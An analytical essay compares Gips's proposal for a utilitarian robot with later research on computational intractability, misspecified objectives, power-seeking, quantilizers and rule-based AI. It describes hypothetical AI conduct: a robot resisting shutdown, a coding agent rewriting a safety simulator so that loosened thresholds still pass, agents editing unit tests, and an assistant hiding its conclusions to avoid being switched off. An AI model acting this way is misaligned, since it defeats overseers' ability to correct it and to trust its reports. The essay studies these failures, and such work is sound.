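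Gips's remark about egoism concerns a smaller difficulty, the number of people whose happiness must be worked out. In a town of 10,000 people, an egoist has to work out one person's happiness instead of 10,000. But a universalist's work grows only in proportion to the number of people, which computers handle well. An egoist still has as many plans to choose from as anyone else.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) focuses on the growth in the number of plans. To isolate this problem, he gives the robot a perfect predictor that reports the moral value of any action or plan in one step. If the robot will perform just one of *n* actions, it has to consult the predictor *n* times. If it may perform several, it can't just pick every action that is good by itself, because actions interact. Mopping the floor and inviting the neighbour over may each be good, but not if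 both happen at noon. The robot therefore has to evaluate every non-empty set of actions, of which there are 2ⁿ − 1. Order can matter too, since inviting the neighbour and mopping after she leaves is a different plan from mopping just before she arrives.

| Possible actions | Evaluations for one action | For any set of actions | For any set in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
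| 30 | 30 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7 × 10³² |

Each extra action roughly doubles the number of sets, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more action in the same time. The problem is therefore intractable, meaning that the computation needed for an exact solution becomes impractical as the number of actions grows.

The calculation is even harder without the perfect predictor. Cloos chose Bayesian networks, and Stenseke collects results showing that exact calculation in them is intractable in general, as is approximating the answer to a guaranteed accuracy. For the second version of the Utilibot, Cloos proposed a method for planning when the robot can't observe everything relevant. If such a plan has no end date, no algorithm can find the best one in every case, however long it runs.

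Cloos had already replied to an earlier form of this objection, which he attributes to Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000), that nobody can calculate all the consequences of all actions for all people for all time. He answers that most utilitarians offer their principle as a criterion of what makes an action right and don't require anyone to decide by applying it directly. That is a good defence of utilitarianism, but it is less useful to a programmer, who has to write some procedure. Cloos's own procedure, maximising expected utility, has the same problem. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, as he notes, so he groups them by their attributes to keep it manageable.

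The intractability results describe the worst case, though, which a robot may seldom meet. Stenseke accepts that small problems stay easy, as the row for four actions shows. His count also allows any action to interact with any other. If ten actions fall into five pairs and only the two members of a pair affect each other, the robot can treat each pair separately and needs 15 evaluations instead of 1,023. Household jobs are often like this. Whether the robot should mop, for example, has no bearing on whether it should order more tea. Similarly, calculation in a Bayesian network is fast if the causes form a simple chain. But a designer might wrongly assume that a problem has such a simple structure.

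A robot may also not need the best plan. Stenseke replies that good approximations are often intractable too, and that the designer has to justify how far a plan can fall short of the best. He imagines a dilemma in which the best solution is worth 100 and the best approximation only 50. But people don't find the best plan either, and if a human carer would have achieved 40, a robot that achieves 50 is worth having. Programs beat the best human players at Go without working out the best move exactly, although Go has a simple board and a clear winner. The intractability results rule out a perfect utilitarian robot but give little indication of how good a robot could be. Stenseke concludes that developers should aim for the "best possible" with limited resources.

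Following moral rules may not save a robot as much computation as one might expect. Gips mentions that utilitarians sometimes regard such rules as "shortcut approximations" of their calculations, which suggests that a robot following them would have less to compute. Stenseke cites some evidence for this from a 2020 analysis by Lindner and colleagues, in which checking a plan against duties took time proportional to the plan's length, while checking it by utilitarian standards was intractable. But he argues that rules save computation only when someone has already done the hard work of ensuring that the robot can recognise when a rule applies and that the rule then gives the right answer. "Do not harm others" may amount to avoiding collisions for a self-driving car, but a robot in a classroom could harm a child in countless ways. If the robot has to reason about its rules in formal logic,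 or work out which rules everyone could accept, it again faces intractable problems, and some that no algorithm can solve.

Stenseke finds that learned virtue has a similar problem. A robot that has learned from examples how to behave can respond almost instantly, but the difficulty shifts to its training. No learning method works well in every possible world. If each of three days can be sunny or rainy, there are eight possible histories, and any forecasting method gets all three days right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one other. A learner therefore has to make an assumption about which patterns to expect, and for moral learning the designer has to justify that assumption. Stenseke acknowledges that machine learning works far better in practice than the theory can explain. That is encouraging for a virtuous robot, but a consequentialist robot could also use machine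 learning to make its forecasts.

The amount of computation needed to predict consequences therefore adds only a little to Gips's case for rules, because it supports only the rules that a robot can check without a forecast. A robot can often obey "Don't deceive" by comparing what it is about to say with what it has stored as true, but to obey "Don't kill" it may need a consequence engine to predict whether an action would kill someone.

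## How do Gips's doubts compare with later objections to maximising agents?

Most of Gips's doubts concern whether anyone could build a utilitarian robot, and only one concerns what would happen if somebody did. After imagining thousands of ethical robots in the world, Gips asks in parentheses, "Would we actually like the consequences?" He doesn't answer the question, and he doesn't discuss whether such a robot might gain power over people or resist their attempts to correct it.

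Nothing in Gips's four-part design would make the robot accept correction. Suppose its owner reaches for the off switch, and the robot predicts 50 units of good if it keeps running, none if it is switched off, and 5 units of annoyance if it pushes the owner's hand away. Resisting scores 45 and allowing the shutdown scores 0, so the robot resists. Asimov's second law would normally have made it obey, but Gips had rejected Asimov's laws.

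The worry predates 1991. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes Marvin Minsky's 1984 warning about programs that make themselves more and more powerful. Minsky thought "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead such programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ask the reader to imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce it throughout the universe forever. They name it the Golem Genie after the golem of Jewish folklore, which in some stories does exactly what people tell it to. In one version, the golem polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

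The genie has two dangerous properties, superpower and literalness. It can reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected, and it acts only on precise specifications, with no common sense to fill the gaps. Muehlhauser and Helm expect an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability to be similar in both respects.

Suppose a programmer tells such a machine to maximise human pleasure, and defines pleasure as neuroscientists do. Muehlhauser and Helm cite an account on which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain spots in the brain add to a sensation. The machine could restructure everyone's brain so that lying motionless on the ground is as pleasurable as possible. If the definition also covers reward signals in digital minds, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its reward signal set to the highest number it can hold.

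If the machine's goal is to minimise human suffering, it can kill everyone painlessly. If the goal is to satisfy desires, it can rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. That would be easier than satisfying their present desires, because those are often inconsistent and can conflict with other people's.

Gips asked how anyone could measure pleasure. In the first of these cases, the programmer has an exact measure, and the machine causes harm by raising its value.

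The argument depends on readers disliking these worlds, and a convinced hedonist might regard a universe full of pleasure as a success. Muehlhauser and Helm don't reject consequentialism altogether, and they end by recommending theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions. Literal interpretation of instructions also looks less inevitable than in 2012, because language models usually interpret ordinary requests as people intend them. But a system that can correctly identify what people want can still have a different objective.

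### A nearly right objective

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study systems whose objectives are close to human values. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its values resemble people's, and release it. Its values count as catastrophic if the result falls to the worst level on the human scale as the agent gets better at optimising, whatever method it uses.

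One of their examples is an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a collision. If the agent scores the first three settings as people do but gives the collision 1.0, it is right about three of the four settings but still crashes the trains, because it chooses the setting with the highest score.

Another is a restaurant agent that values the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, as people do, but weighs them differently. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between meals, *m*, and satisfaction, *s*. The true value is *m* × *s*, but the agent maximises 3*m* + *s*.

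| Meals (*m*) | Satisfaction (*s*) | Robot's score, 3*m* + *s* | True value, *m* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 26 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The robot gains 2 points for each unit of effort it moves from satisfaction to meals, so it moves all ten. The true value is then 0, when it could have been 25. Up to *m* = 5, the restaurant gets better as the score rises, so people testing a less capable robot might find nothing wrong.

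Both the addition and the factor of 3 cause the trouble. A robot that maximised *m*³ × *s* would also favour meals, but it would choose *m* = 7.5 and *s* = 2.5, for a true value of 18.75. In a sum, plenty of one thing can make up for having none of another. The justice objection to Gips's formula is similar, though the formula adds across people instead of goods.

Cross and colleagues prove a general result about agents that care about everything people care about. A state is efficient if one good thing can increase only when another decreases. If the range of possible states is bounded, some agent of this kind will drive human value down to a given level if and only if at least one efficient state is that bad. In the restaurant, ten meals and no satisfaction is an efficient state. The product *m* × *s* illustrates the theorem but doesn't strictly satisfy it, because the theorem requires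 extra meals to have some value even when satisfaction is 0. Adding a tiny bonus for each meal and each unit of satisfaction would fix that.

The theorem shows that bad objectives of this kind exist, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce them, because the model doesn't include information about which objectives training tends to produce.

### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

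In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, as Gips's evaluation function does.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a disastrous blackout. The designer could close this loophole after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many loopholes to list in advance.

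In Marklund and colleagues' formal model, the designer gives the agent an approximation of the true objective before it learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected score. They define catastrophe by reference to two outcomes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two.

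Their main theorem gives the least information about the true objective that the designer must supply to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between two biased coins. The first coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold. The second's is the average true value an agent gets from the best uninformed objective, plus half the standard deviation. *D* grows roughly with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to divide by *p* because most safe outcomes may turn out to be impossible, so the agent needs a long list of alternatives.

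If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on the numbers one assumes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for the coding agent, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

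The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not from one group to another. A broad lesson such as "keep the power on" might rule out bad outcomes in many groups at once, so the real requirement could be much smaller. Marklund and colleagues also leave open how far their result applies to systems whose developers stop training before release, because those systems don't explicitly maximise an objective in use.

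### Would the robot seek power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. His agents maximise expected utility and have randomly generated utility functions. The random process favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of utility functions, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes.

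If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to take it. If the option widens the range of possible outcomes in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it. Survival is usually such an option, because a robot that is still running can do nothing and get roughly what would have happened without it.

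But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth has an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest has an expected utility of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So we can't say which option an agent will probably choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney concludes that the argument is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is attractive under nearly every goal.

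He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals. But Gips's robot would have a reason to seek power even if its goal were exactly right. It could usually do more good with control of a hospital's budget than without it, and even more with control of a government. Tarsney points out that an agent might be averse to seeking power itself. Gips's formula doesn't allow for such an aversion, because it scores only how well things turn out for people.

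### Settling for less than the best

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a maximiser tasked with winning money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market. A quantilizer ranks the available actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

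In the restaurant example, there are eleven ways to divide the effort into whole units, and their true values average 15. A maximiser of 3*m* + *s* gets 0, while a quantilizer that picks from the six divisions with the highest scores averages 15.8. With the true objective, *m* × *s*, the quantilizer would average 21.8 and a maximiser would get 25. The quantilizer gives up some value when the objective is right, but it offers protection when the objective is wrong.

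The protection depends on which actions the quantilizer starts from. If it samples from the things people normally do, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was for them. Suppose people cause a disaster once in a million actions and *q* is 0.001. The quantilizer then causes one at most once in a thousand actions. Even that may be too often, since a thousand independent actions at that rate have about a 63% chance of including at least one disaster. The quantilizer will also hardly ever do things that people would almost never think of, and one of those might be curing a disease.

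Cross and colleagues favour such designs partly because they might be easier to redirect, whereas a maximiser might try to get around a correction. Marklund and colleagues prove that an agent with a poor objective can do better than an uninformed one if developers limit how hard it optimises. They can do this by keeping it close to a safe starting policy or stopping its training early. Both methods give up some of what a more capable agent could achieve, so Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what people want as it works.

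*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* proposes HedonMed, a utilitarian medical assistant that satisfices, meaning it looks for an action that is good enough instead of the best one. If it can't finish its calculations in time, it falls back on rules of thumb such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes". This helps with the computational problem Stenseke describes. Even without maximising, though, HedonMed overrides a patient's wishes in the rare cases where it calculates that the patient's welfare requires it.

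Extreme actions may also meet a standard of "good enough". If the restaurant robot's target is a score of 20, it can stop at *m* = 5, the best division, but *m* = 10 also meets the target. As a further safeguard, HedonMed has a decisive reason not to give any verdict so inhumane that everyone would agree to "pull its plug". This is meant to keep its advice acceptable, but it also gives the machine a reason to hide its conclusions in order to stay switched on.

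### Would a maximiser drown in possibilities?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that a strict maximiser would never get far enough to be dangerous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, more than any physical computer could compare. The real world offers even more possibilities. Heylighen applies this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To remove every obstacle, it would have to plan for termites, rust, hurricanes and software bugs. It would also have to consider how its plans interact, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites creates a risk of rust.

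Heylighen thinks that people and language models avoid this explosion because they pick plausible next steps, guided by many values at once, rather than maximising a single utility function. A language model has absorbed such values from human writing, so he thinks it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material for paperclips.

Like Stenseke's results, this rules out only perfect maximisation. The agent at the energy company only has to notice that looser thresholds mean fewer outages, and doesn't need a list of every obstacle. Heylighen accepts that pressure to maximise one measure encourages such shortcuts. Language models sometimes take them too. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, which check small pieces of code, to improve their benchmark scores. Values learned from human writing may well rule out the most grotesque plans, but evidently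 not all bad ones.

### Are rules safer?

Gips saw more hope in moral rules, but D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that an AI that follows rules could be dangerous too. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than those for benefiting them. Having a child brings about both the child's pains and pleasures, so this principle seems to forbid having children unless the pleasures are dramatically greater.

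An AI that accepted the argument might simply refuse to help people have children. But some deontologists think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from committing larger ones later. If the AI agreed with them and expected people to use it to create 10²³ new beings, it might prefer to kill or disable the roughly ten billion people alive now.

A ban on doing anything that might cause serious harm would leave the AI unable to act, because almost every action has some chance of causing such harm. The designer could instead forbid only actions whose risk exceeds some threshold. But if every available action were forbidden, the AI would have no basis for choosing one that killed a thousand people over one that killed everybody.

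These cases arise only if an AI follows a theory as single-mindedly as the Golem Genie would. Gert's rules, which Gips had in mind, also forbid killing. Hardly anyone could advocate an exception for killing everybody to prevent births, but the robot would have to recognise that. D'Alessandro concludes that safety should come before morality when the possible harm is catastrophic, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models combines values, which it explains, with a few firm rules for especially high-stakes cases.

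### The wrong sum, done well

Gips mostly doubts that a robot could do the utilitarian calculation, while later critics fear a capable system that maximises the wrong thing. The first problem can lead to the second through the evaluation function. If nobody knows how to put Ann's and Ben's happiness on a common scale, a programmer who builds the robot anyway has to guess, and the robot then maximises a score based on that guess, even if it is wrong.

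Suppose the robot guesses that Ben's happiness is twice what it really is, and it can take things from Ann and give them to Ben. With each transfer, Ann loses 1.5 units of happiness and Ben gains 1, so the true total falls by 0.5. The robot counts Ben's gain as 2 and calculates an improvement of 0.5, so it makes every transfer it can. A household robot that can make ten transfers lowers the true total by 5 units, while a robot that runs an economy and can make a billion lowers it by 500 million. Better prediction and faster planning would let the robot make more transfers, but each one would do the same harm.
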